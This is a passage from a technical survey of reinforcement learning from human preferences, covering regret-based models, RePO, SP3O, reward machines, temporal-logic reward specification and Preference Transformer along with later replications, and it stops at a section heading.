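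In its simplest version, the method multiplies together the probabilities that its current policy assigns to the actions in each clip. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.7 for the two actions in clip A, and 0.2 and 0.3 for those in clip B. The products are 0.56 and 0.06, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match people's choices.

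Learning from preferences then becomes an ordinary supervised-learning problem. The program doesn't have to work out the best policy again for every candidate reward, as it does when it learns a reward from regret. The arbitrary constant also disappears, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. But the designer gets no reward function to reuse when the environment changes, and the method still assumes that people recognise good decisions.

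Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, adapt the regret model to step-by-step reasoning. They assume that a person who reads part of a solution imagines how its author will continue, and compares this with the best possible solution. Suppose the delivery robot is ten moves from its destination and makes one move in the right direction, but drives so erratically that it is expected to need 15 more moves instead of 9. The original regret model gives that move a regret of 0, because it was the best one available, while the new model gives it a regret of 6, because the expected total is 16 moves instead of 10.

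The RePO method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores an output by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was. RePO adds a penalty for how far the later choices of the policy that produced the output are likely to stray from those of the best policy. Calculating this exactly would require generating many continuations, so RePO estimates it from the rest of the existing response.

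Kim and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 16,000 synthetic comparisons of general responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which another language model judges the answers, the smaller model had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% with RePO and 23.9% with DPO. After separate training on about 69,000 pairs, the smaller model solved 80.5% of school maths problems with RePO and 77.3% with DPO. RePO's advantage over other methods is less clear. KTO, which is based on the assumption that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains, scored higher than RePO on the Arena-Hard benchmark at both model sizes, and on several maths tests with the larger model.

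One experiment tested whether RePO already treats an unfinished solution as worse than a finished one. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and added up to 30,000 comparisons in which the full solution was preferred. These comparisons raised the smaller model's school-maths score by about 5 points with DPO but barely changed it with RePO. This suggests that RePO's formula already favours finished solutions, which DPO had to learn to do from the extra comparisons.

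None of this shows that people judge reasoning by regret, because in the maths data a solution was preferred if its answer was correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise would produce the same preferences. RePO may still be a better way to train a model, even if it describes human raters poorly.

SP3O (Assmus and colleagues, August 2026) assumes less about what people know. It assumes that viewers add the discounted rewards in a segment to a rough estimate of the rewards that will follow if the agent keeps behaving the same way, so they don't need to know the best policy. This is close to bootstrapped return, but SP3O improves the policy directly instead of learning a reward.

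The assumption leads to a trade-off in the length of the clips. Very short clips rely heavily on viewers' guesses about the future. Longer clips reduce this reliance, but people can compare fewer of them in the same viewing time. Assmus and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error:

error ≤ √(L × log(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

Here L is the length of a clip, N is the total number of steps people watch, and ν is the largest possible error in their guesses. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With γ = 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 steps to 50 cuts the contribution of bad guesses from 0.96ν to 0.61ν but makes the first term about three times as large. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with N, as the bound predicts.

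On the longest episodes of three simulated robot tasks, SP3O with a suitable clip length outperformed three other methods that learn without a reward model. In another test, the researchers used comparisons of individual sentences to train a language model to produce less toxic text. SP3O beat an online version of DPO and did about as well as P3O, which compares whole responses. As responses became longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other two methods slowed down.

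The people in these experiments were simulated too. In the robot tasks, their estimate of future reward was the reward the agent went on to collect, and each simulated person answered the same question 50 times so that the program could estimate a probability. In the language task, a toxicity detector scored each sentence on its own, so expectations about the future played no role. SP3O has not yet been tested with the inaccurate estimates of the future that its theory allows.

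Showing people whole trajectories is a simpler way to avoid choosing the wrong model. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do this to limit errors from a wrong preference model. For complete trajectories from the same starting state, the partial-return and regret models agree unless the environment's transitions are random. Whole trajectories can take a long time to watch, though, and few people could compare two drives that each last several hours.

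### Changing the people instead

Designers can also try to make people's answers fit the formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in experiments with the delivery game.

In the first experiment, one group saw each clip's score so far beside it, another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use these numbers. The experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all, because in real use nobody knows the rewards needed to calculate the numbers.

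A second experiment taught people to work out one of the two quantities and had them practise choosing by it, with feedback. The partial-return group learned, for example, to ignore how much the van looked likely to earn later. The researchers also changed the question to match, asking the partial-return group which path had "the highest score so far". The third approach changed only the question.

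The table shows how often people's choices matched the model that the researchers were aiming for, first in the control group and then in the group they tried to influence:

| Method | People per group | Aiming for partial return | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
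| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers and training them both worked when the game stayed the same. When participants trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with different rewards, the partial-return training carried over but the regret training had no effect. The researchers suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group, and was less confident in its calculations. Regret training also had less room to help because untrained people's choices already fitted the regret model fairly well.

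The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many recruits for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the same-game training experiment, they dropped 9 of 19 recruits from both the control and partial-return groups but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have taught people more about the game. The researchers doubt that this explains the results, because a better understanding of the rewards should have improved the fit to both models, but each group moved mainly towards the model it was taught.

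A better fit did not always produce a better reward. After the same-game training, the partial-return group's answers followed the partial-return model much more closely than the control group's did, but the rewards learned from them with the partial-return formula still often failed to produce good driving. The likely cause is the arbitrary constant, because few of the clips ended early. When the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons between a van that arrived early and one that was still driving, the learned rewards led to good driving more often.

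### Clearer answers or more convenient ones?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they aim to change how people express their values without changing the values. There is a good case for this, because "Which path do you prefer?" can be a question about the outcome so far, the driver's skill or the likely result, and it is easy to misinterpret a choice without knowing which question the person answered. Avoiding instructions doesn't guarantee a neutral answer either. The researchers cite evidence that people who believe their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the behaviour they want. A clear instruction at least establishes what the answer means.

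Participants agreed with the partial-return rule less often than with the regret rule. After the same-game training, the researchers asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. In the spaceship game, the averages were 6.6 and 4.8. Many people in the partial-return groups evidently gave answers that they didn't think identified the better path.

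That need not matter if everyone understands the task as reporting a score. A person can state which van has earned more so far and still think the other one drove better. Problems arise if the designer treats the report as the person's overall verdict, or if the instruction leaves out something the person cares about and no other question covers it.

The experiments can't settle how serious this is, because the researchers gave participants the values as points. The researchers could then check whether a learned reward matched those points, and participants could add them up. Someone judging a backflip or a conversation has no points to add, so training that person to report partial returns would mean asking them to invent a score for each moment.

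The owner who wants matching shutters cannot express that preference faithfully by giving each colour a fixed number of points and comparing totals. If the owner learned to answer this way anyway, the answers could pass the test for additive preferences and fit the partial-return model almost perfectly. The robot would then learn which colour scores higher for each shutter, but nothing in the data would show that the owner wanted them to match.

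## How can a reward that depends on history be specified?

A designer who knows what the shutter owner wants can add the colour of the left shutter to the robot's state. Many other wishes require the same kind of addition. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) describes a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) gives the examples of bringing coffee after a request and entering a restricted area only with permission.

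Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove set out a framework for such tasks in 1996. Their decision process has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an ordinary one, but the reward at each step may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of a trajectory is still a discounted sum:

value = R(step 1) + γ × R(steps 1 to 2) + γ² × R(steps 1 to 3) + …

The framework therefore keeps the addition and gives up only the requirement that a step earn the same reward whatever came before it.

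### Adding just enough memory

The most efficient planning algorithms can't handle this process directly, because they assume that the current state determines the reward. Bacchus and colleagues therefore translate it into an ordinary process with more states. Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the translation with an agent that earns a reward the first time it reaches a goal, but not on later visits. The original state records only whether the agent is at the goal. One extra bit records whether it has been there before, which turns two states into four:

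| | Never at the goal before | At the goal before |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal | 0 | 0 |
| At the goal | 1 | 0 |

The reward is now Markov, since each of the four states has a fixed reward. For the translation to be valid, every new state must correspond to one of the old ones, with the same actions and transition probabilities. Every trajectory must also receive the same reward at every step as before. The best policy for the larger process is then also the best for the original task, as long as the agent keeps the extra bit up to date.

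Planning slows down as the number of states grows, so researchers try to add as little memory as possible. Finding the smallest adequate set of states can take a long time. Thiébaux and colleagues' method creates new states only when a search for a good plan reaches them.

A designer also has to decide when to check a rule, because the same rule can express different preferences depending on when it is checked. Suppose the rule is that the robot must have served every coffee request. If the robot earns 1 point at every step where this is true, it misses out on 10 points by leaving a request open for ten steps. Brafman and colleagues also describe a version that checks the rule only once, when the robot chooses to stop. Without discounting, a robot that serves every coffee an hour late earns as much in that version as one that serves them promptly.

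### A machine that hands out rewards

A reward machine is a compact way to specify both the memory and the rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it over a set of events that matter for the task, such as picking up coffee. A labelling function detects which of these events occur when the agent takes an action. The machine itself has four parts:

- **States:** a finite set of machine states, one of which is the starting state.
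- **Terminal states:** a possibly empty set of states that end the task.
- **Transition function:** a rule that gives the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred.
- **Reward function:** a rule that gives each machine state its own Markov reward for the agent's actions in the environment.

In a *simple* reward machine, the reward is just a number that depends on the machine state and the latest events. Toro Icarte and colleagues use one for an agent that moves around an office floor. It should fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any of the decorations, which would break them:

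| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0: no coffee yet | Reaches coffee | u1 | 0 |
| u0: no coffee yet | Reaches office, or no event | u0 | 0 |
| u1: carrying coffee | Reaches office | End | 1 |
| u1: carrying coffee | Reaches coffee, or no event | u1 | 0 |
| u0 or u1 | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Suppose the agent walks to the office empty-handed, goes back for coffee and then returns:

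| Step | Agent moves to | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor | u0 | u0 | 0 |
| 2 | Office | u0 | u0 | 0 |
| 3 | Corridor | u0 | u0 | 0 |
| 4 | Coffee | u0 | u1 | 0 |
| 5 | Corridor | u1 | u1 | 0 |
| 6 | Office | u1 | End | 1 |

Steps 2 and 6 are the same move from the corridor into the office, but only step 6 earns a reward.

Representing the shutter owner's preference takes three machine states before the end: nothing painted, left shutter painted amber, and left shutter painted blue. A row of 30 shutters takes only one more state, "mismatch", provided the robot's own state shows which shutter is last.

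### Why ordinary reinforcement learning works again

Adding the machine state to the agent's position removes the rewards' dependence on history, which remains if the state is the position alone. An office floor with 100 squares and two machine states, u0 and u1, gives 200 combined states, plus those in which the task has ended. The position changes as before, and the table of rules determines how the machine state changes.

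Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with the coffee two moves to its left and the office three moves to its right, and γ is 0.9. If it already has coffee, it should go right, and the reward on the third move is worth 0.9² = 0.81 now. If it has no coffee, it should go left. The whole trip then takes seven moves, so the reward is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. A fixed policy that looks only at the square would choose the same direction in both cases, so it could never fetch the coffee and then deliver it. With the combined state, any standard algorithm can learn both values and both directions.

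The machine can also speed up learning because it shows the agent how the task divides into parts. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested three ways of using this information.

**Counterfactual experience** lets an agent learn several things from one move. When the agent walks into the office without coffee, an ordinary algorithm learns only that this earns nothing in u0. Counterfactual experience also uses the machine's rules to work out what the move would have earned in u1, and the agent learns from that too. It may therefore already know the way to the office when it first finds the coffee. The method still converges to the best policy when combined with a standard learning algorithm for small state spaces.

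**Reward shaping** adds small rewards along the way. The designer gives each machine state a number, called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward of every step:

γ × potential(next state) − potential(current state)

For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 for u0, −1 for u1 and 0 at the end. A step without any event earns an extra 0.09 before the agent has coffee and 0.1 afterwards, which encourages the agent to pick up the coffee. In a discounted sum, the intermediate potentials cancel as the intermediate scores do in the telescoping identity. Every completed episode gains exactly 0.9 in total, whether the agent delivers the coffee or breaks a decoration, so the best policy doesn't change. Shaping helped two of the three algorithms tested on small grids but didn't help in tasks with continuous states.

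**Hierarchical learning** trains a separate policy for each transition, such as getting coffee or reaching the office, and another policy to choose between them. It often learns fastest at first, but it can settle on a worse solution because each transition's policy ignores what comes next. For example, the coffee policy may go to the nearest coffee station even if using another one would make the whole route shorter.

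In one experiment, a simulated running robot called the Half-Cheetah had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. It received 1,000 points per lap, minus a small penalty for using large forces. With counterfactual experience, the robot averaged about nine laps by the end of training. With hierarchical learning, which treats the stages separately, it completed about six, because it ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot. The standard algorithm without either aid was no better than random after 30 million steps. Hierarchical learning did best on another task, which only required reaching a distant point quickly. Treating the stages separately works when the end of one stage has little effect on the next.

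### What a finite machine can and cannot express

A machine with one state can express any Markov reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that with more states, the reward can also depend on history, but only through differences that a finite set of regular expressions can capture. A regular expression is a pattern built from single steps using sequence, alternatives and repetition. One example is "anything, then coffee, then anything, then office".

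A machine with a fixed number of states can't count without limit. Suppose a robot receives a number of requests and should then make exactly that many deliveries. A machine with ten states can't distinguish all eleven counts from 0 to 10. It must be in the same state after two different counts, say 3 and 7, so it will give the same rewards for the same deliveries afterwards. If the number of requests has a limit, a large enough machine can handle them. A machine can also represent the care robot's pill rule, but if it checks the rule every minute, it needs about 480 states to time the eight hours.

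A reward machine can reproduce the peak-end rule if the reward at each step is the change in the peak-end score. If its events are whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, it needs 66 states for the possible pairs of worst and latest rating, and one for the start.

No reward machine can do the same for the average rating if an episode can last indefinitely. Suppose one minute of pain rated 10 is followed by painless minutes. The average falls to 5, then 3.33, then 2.5, by ever smaller amounts. A finite machine that keeps receiving the same event must eventually return to an earlier state, after which its rewards repeat in a cycle and can't keep shrinking to match these drops. Clips of equal length avoid this problem, because a one-state machine that adds up the ratings ranks them the same way the average does.

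### From a written rule to an automaton

Drawing a machine by hand is easy for the coffee task but harder for a long list of requirements. A designer can instead write each requirement as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language with terms for time. Bacchus and colleagues used a logic with operators for "previously" and "since". With it, a designer can reward having coffee now if someone requested it earlier.

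Brafman and colleagues start with a list of formulas and a reward for satisfying each one. An algorithm translates each formula into a finite automaton, which reads the trajectory one step at a time and is in an accepting state whenever the trajectory so far satisfies the formula. The combined state consists of the environment's state and the current state of every automaton. After each step, the agent receives the reward for each automaton that is in an accepting state.

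For example, a rule might require a robot to get new permission for each visit to a restricted area. The automaton for this rule has the states "no permission", "permission granted" and "rule broken". Granting permission moves it from "no permission" to "permission granted", and entering the area then moves it back. Entering without permission moves it to "rule broken", where it stays.

Some temporal logics can't express everything that a reward machine can. The widely used linear temporal logic on finite traces is weaker than regular expressions and can't express, for example, "this has happened an even number of times". Brafman and colleagues use linear dynamic logic, which can express exactly what regular expressions can. In the worst case, the size of the automaton built from a formula grows doubly exponentially with the formula's length, although they say that it is usually manageable.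 Combining rules also multiplies the number of states, so ten rules with two states each can produce 1,024 combinations.

The total reward is still additive across formulas, so satisfying one formula adds the same amount whether or not the others are satisfied. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for locking the front door and 1 point for locking the back door. It gets half the points for locking only one, although the house may be hardly safer than with both unlocked. The designer can correct this by rewarding only a formula that requires both doors to be locked, but has to notice the interaction first.

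### Learning the machine

If nobody can write the machine down, a program can try to infer it. The simplest evidence is a record of an agent's rewards. In the coffee run, entering the office from the corridor earned 0 once and 1 later. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) calls this a reward conflict. The paper's program searches for a machine that puts the agent in different machine states on the two occasions, to explain the different rewards. It starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no machine of the current size resolves every conflict. Most earlier methods needed a designer to name the relevant events, but this one infers the relevant transitions from the data.

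This approach fails when rewards are noisy. If the same sequence of events earns 0.95 on one day and 1.05 on another, no ordinary reward machine fits both. Even when the sequences differ, a program may keep adding states to explain random variation. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an extended version of a 2022 paper, lets the machine issue random rewards from a fixed range instead of exact numbers. The paper's program accepts a machine if every observed reward is close enough to the average the machine predicts. If adjusting the averages can't achieve this, the program searches for a new machine with as few states as possible.

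They tested it on a mining game, in which an agent has to find equipment, collect ore and sell it at uncertain prices, and on a farming game. The program learned the best policy in both. A method for noise-free rewards ran out of time in both because it kept building larger machines to fit the noise. Another method replayed each surprising trajectory to average out the noise. It learned more slowly in the mining game and got stuck in the farming game, where the same trajectory rarely occurred twice.

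The largest possible error has to be known in advance, and the errors must not hide real differences. For example, the program can't reliably distinguish an event with rewards between 0 and 1 from one with rewards between 0.1 and 0.2, even though their averages differ. These conditions may hold for a sensor with a specified tolerance, but people's ratings don't come with a maximum error.

Another obstacle is that a robot with a camera receives images, not events. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, assume that the designer knows the machine but not which images correspond to which events. A neural network estimates the events from the images, a probabilistic version of the machine converts these estimates into predicted rewards, and the network is trained on the prediction errors. In one task, the agent has to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any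 order. The network could consistently swap the pickaxe and the door and still predict every reward correctly, because the three are interchangeable in the machine. Such mistakes, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts, do no harm in this task but would matter if a later task required the door to come last. Umili and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the shortcuts a given task allows.

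In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer a reward machine from the states an agent passes through and the policy it follows, without observing rewards, event labels or machine states. They also work out which trajectories provide enough information to do this. So far they have demonstrated the method on small grids.

### Learning a machine from comparisons

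The memory that a reward depends on can also be learned from comparisons. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces REMAP, an algorithm that asks a teacher which of two event sequences is better, or whether they are equally good. In the coffee task, the teacher prefers "coffee, office" to "office, office". Since both sequences end with the same event, their first events must have left the machine in different states. REMAP groups sequences that behave alike under every continuation it has tried, and gives each group a machine state. A solver then finds reward values that fit the teacher's answers.

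REMAP then proposes a complete machine. If the machine is wrong, the teacher must supply a sequence it gets wrong and the correct reward for that sequence. The process always ends with the smallest correct machine. For a machine with four states and two possible reward values, the teacher checks at most five proposals. The number of comparisons grows slightly faster than the number of sequences tested. In the experiments, testing N sequences took about 0.21 × N × ln N comparisons, or roughly 1,500 for 1,000 sequences.

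These results came from 14 gridworld tasks in which the teacher was a program that never made a mistake. People would find the job harder because they would have to find errors in an automaton and give the correct reward as a number, though another version of REMAP replaces the search for errors with randomly chosen test sequences.

REMAP's comparisons also differ from the ones people usually make, because its teacher compares the rewards at the end of two sequences, not their sums. Suppose a robot delivers coffee repeatedly. One sequence contains two deliveries followed by an idle step, and the other ends with its only delivery. The teacher prefers the second because its last step earned 1 instead of 0, but most people asked to compare the robot's work would choose the first. The method would suit people better if each machine state stood for a verdict on the whole sequence so far. Hsiung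 and colleagues suggest such a use for driving, with the verdicts safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. The telescoping identity could then turn each change of verdict into a reward.

Reinforcement learning from automaton feedback has a name that resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, but an automaton supplies all the preferences. In *RLAF* (2025), Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues give the automaton a list of subgoals and rank trajectories by the following score, or by a variant that values the automaton's transitions:

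score = w₁ × (subgoals completed in order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal)

The weight w₁ is much larger than w₂. With weights of 100 and 1, an agent that has the coffee and stops six squares from the office scores 94, and an agent that stops one square short of the coffee scores −1. The program uses only the ranking and learns a reward from it, much as Christiano and colleagues did from human choices, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of each reward. Alinejad and colleagues report that the resulting policies often perform better than those trained with hand-written reward machines. This is evidence that comparisons can teach an agent a task with a required order when the teacher applies one rule consistently, but not that people rank trajectories by counting subgoals.

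### How well do reward machines describe what people want?

Reward machines suit preferences about order, prerequisites and prohibitions. For example, a nurse should check a patient's allergies before giving a drug, and a cleaner shouldn't walk across a floor after mopping it. In both cases, a person can describe what matters using a few events, which a small machine can track. The person can also inspect the machine and spot a missing rule, which is harder with a neural network. But the designer can still forget something, and Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't solve this general problem of specifying rewards.

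The dependence on event labels is a serious limitation, because someone has to decide in advance which events matter and a detector has to recognise them. If a detector is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it will make at least one mistake in about 63% of 100-step episodes. A single mistake can affect later rewards. If the detector misses the agent picking up the coffee, the machine stays in u0 and the delivery earns no reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect detectors and left noisy ones as an open problem. Umili and colleagues mention methods that instead track how likely each event is.

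Machines are also poorly suited to qualities that come in degrees. A machine can reward the agent's current behaviour by degree, as the running task does when it penalises large forces, but it has to sort the past into a finite number of categories. How smoothly a robot moves depends on how much the forces on its joints change from one moment to the next, so a machine for the Half-Cheetah would have to store the previous force on each of six joints. Even if each force were rounded to one of ten levels, the machine would need a million states. It is simpler to include the previous action in the environment's state and use a Markov reward that penalises the change.

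People often care about both the order of events and how they are carried out. Someone watching a robot serve soup may insist that the bowl be on the table before the robot pours, and may also want it to pour gently. A reward machine can enforce the order, but someone still has to decide how many points gentle pouring is worth. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that a person define the machine's states and transitions and a program infer the rewards from demonstrations. When people can't name the relevant events, researchers can try training a neural network on their labels to learn what information to keep from the history.

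## Can history-dependent rewards be learned from human judgments?

To learn a history-dependent reward from people's judgments, a neural network must learn both what to remember and how to use that memory to reward each step. Networks can do this when the judgments come from a program with a known memory. The evidence from human judgments is weaker, because a network that takes past steps as input can do better than one that doesn't for reasons unrelated to history dependence.

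### Bags of unlabelled steps

In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) treat the task as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which labels belong to groups of items, called bags, rather than to single items. For example, a doctor may label a tissue slide as cancerous without marking which parts contain the tumour. In their setup, the bag is a trajectory, the items are its steps, and the label is a score for the whole trajectory.

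The model carries a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that summarises the past. At each step t, it updates this list and calculates a reward:

h(t) = δ(h(t−1), step t)

r(t) = R(step t, h(t))

predicted score = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T)

Training adjusts the update rule δ and the reward rule R to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual scores. The hidden state plays the same role as a reward machine's states, but nobody has to write down the events or the rules. Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward.

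They tested the method on five tasks. In two of them, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and its state records only its position:

- **Key:** the agent earns 1 point for every step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key.
- **Charger:** each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1. Each step in the treasure zone then earns the current charge, so 20 steps of charging make the treasure worth 0.4 points per step.

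A Markov model has to give the treasure zone the same reward whether or not the agent has the key. On the key task, its mean squared error in predicting scores was 7.76, compared with 0.36 to 0.49 for three recurrent models. The typical error was therefore about 2.8 points for the Markov model and 0.6 to 0.7 points for the recurrent models. The charger task requires a memory that varies by degrees. In a simpler test of this ability, where a dial's setting multiplies later values, the Markov model's mean squared error was 5.49 and the recurrent models' were between 0.11 and 0.43.

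A model can predict the total well and still divide it badly among the steps. One recurrent model estimated the score of the trajectory so far and took each change in this estimate as a reward, as in the telescoping identity. It had the lowest error for total scores on the key task, but its error for individual rewards was 0.010, almost as high as the Markov model's 0.011. The two models that calculated rewards directly and added them up had errors of 0.001 and 0.002. Early and colleagues suspect that the first model did worse on individual rewards because it never calculated them during training.

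As with a reward machine, the agent also needs access to the memory. Agents trained with the true reward but without the hidden information did poorly. Agents given the reward and hidden state from the best recurrent model did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and hidden information, and did better on two of the five tasks.

All the labels were synthetic. A program calculated the exact score of thousands of trajectories, whereas people usually find it easier to compare two clips than to assign a number. To imitate human error, the researchers swapped some labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best recurrent model did as badly as the Markov model with perfect labels. But people's mistakes may not be random like these swaps. The experiments show that a network can recover a memory that the labels depend on,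 but they don't show whether human labels depend on one.

### Preference Transformer

Real people supplied the comparisons for Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, whose model drops two assumptions of the partial-return model. It lets a step's reward depend on earlier steps, and it lets some steps count more than others:

score of a clip = w(1) × r(1) + w(2) × r(2) + … + w(H) × r(H)

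The reward r(t) depends on steps 1 to t, while the weight w(t) depends on the whole clip, including later steps. The difference between two clips' scores goes into the usual logistic formula. If each reward depends only on the current step and all the weights are 1, the model is the same as the partial-return model.

The network is a transformer, the type used in large language models. Its first part produces a list of numbers for each step, using only that step and the ones before it. The final layer turns each list into a reward. For each step, it also divides a total of 1 among all the steps in the clip according to their relevance to that step. The weight w(t) is the average share that step t receives, so the weights add up to 1 and the score is a weighted average of the rewards.

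Suppose a walking robot falls on the third step of clip A and gets rewards of 1, 1, −5 and 0. In clip B it moves slowly and gets −1 on every step. With equal weights, A scores −0.75 and B scores −1, so A is slightly better. If the network gives the fall a weight of 0.7 and the other steps 0.1 each, A scores −3.3 and B stays at −1. The predicted probability that a person prefers B rises from 0.44 to 0.91.

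The formula can represent preferences that a sum of fixed rewards cannot. It can make the reward for the right shutter's colour depend on the colour of the left one. It can also follow the peak-end rule by giving half the weight to the worst moment and half to the last.

Kim and colleagues made the comparisons themselves, choosing between three-second clips of simulated robots. They collected between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each data set. For a four-legged robot in a maze, their instructions were to favour reaching the goal quickly, and to mark down a clip if the robot had fallen or was heading away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the robot in the other clip. They then trained policies on recorded behaviour using the learned rewards. The table shows average scores, with 100 for expert performance in the first two columns and success rates in the third:

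| Reward used | Maze | Hopping and walking | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |
| Recurrent model | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Markov model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |

Preference Transformer did best of the three learned rewards in every column, by a wide margin in the maze. Access to history alone doesn't explain its success, because the recurrent model also has access to history, yet it did only slightly better than the Markov model in the maze and worse with the robot arm.

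A separate demonstration is better evidence for memory. A one-legged robot learned to do double backflips from 300 human comparisons, while a robot trained with a Markov reward did not. A reward for a double backflip has to depend on how many rotations the robot has already completed.

### The weights disappear in training

The weights help to explain people's choices, but Preference Transformer doesn't use them to train the policy. The agent gets only r(t), which the network calculates from the most recent steps. In the example above, the robot would earn −3 in total in clip A and −4 in clip B. Training would therefore favour clip A, which includes the fall, although the model predicts that people would choose clip B 91% of the time.

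In the maze experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over, which fits the idea that people focus on critical moments. But they trained the policy without the weights, so its performance can't confirm that idea. They left training with the weights to future work.

The policies had no memory either, since they chose actions from the current state alone. In an additional experiment, the researchers gave the agent the previous step's predicted reward, which carries a little information about the past. The average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in the maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in the hopping and walking tasks. The researchers suspect that the training algorithm was too closely tuned to Markov problems. The best results came from agents without memory, on tasks where such agents can perform well.

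### When a plain network does as well

Later experiments found a much smaller advantage, or none. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, retrained both models on four data sets of human comparisons of hopping and walking robots. In the original results, Preference Transformer led the Markov model by an average of 21 points on these data sets. Much of this lead came from one data set, on which the Markov model scored 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 between runs. In the new runs it scored 64.3 on that data set, and the average lead shrank to 3 points. Gao and colleagues found that choices such as how to normalise the rewards can greatly affect the scores.

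Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the models on eight robot-arm tasks, with 500 comparisons per task. The table gives the success rates on four of them and the average for all eight:

| Task | Markov model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever | 51% | 82% |
| Turn a dial | 50% | 69% |
| Sweep | 80% | 43% |
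| Close a box | 10% | 0.3% |
| Average of all eight | 40% | 41% |

A program made these comparisons by adding up the task's own rewards, so both the gains and the losses arose without any history-dependent preferences to learn.

LiRE, the method Choi and colleagues propose, averaged 75% on the same tasks with a Markov reward. It inserts each new clip into a ranked list by comparing it with a few clips already there, so 500 answers reveal the order of many more pairs. It also changes the formula that connects scores to choices. On these tasks, getting more information from each answer helped far more than adding memory. LiRE also did better in a small test with 200 human comparisons, but that test didn't include Preference Transformer.

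Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a plain Markov network produced better policies than Preference Transformer on simulated running tasks. They used 2,000 crowdsourced human comparisons per data set. Preference Transformer's results also fluctuated more during training.

To find out why, Tu and colleagues plotted the rewards for a hopping robot that fell after 712 steps. The Markov network's rewards followed the robot's jumps, landings and final fall. The transformer's rewards barely changed with these events, and for the first 600 steps they repeated every 200 steps. The transformer was trained on 200-step clips but had to label episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and Tu and colleagues suspect that it couldn't handle positions beyond step 200. Cutting a long episode into 200-step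 pieces avoids those positions, but it resets the transformer's memory at every cut and can make the rewards periodic.

This is a fault in how the transformer labels long episodes, not evidence that people's preferences are Markov. Kim and colleagues used a moving window of recent steps, which should avoid both problems. But a designer who lets a reward depend on history has to decide how much history to supply, and can get this wrong. A Markov reward doesn't require that decision and works the same way at every step.

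### Rewards that depend on what follows

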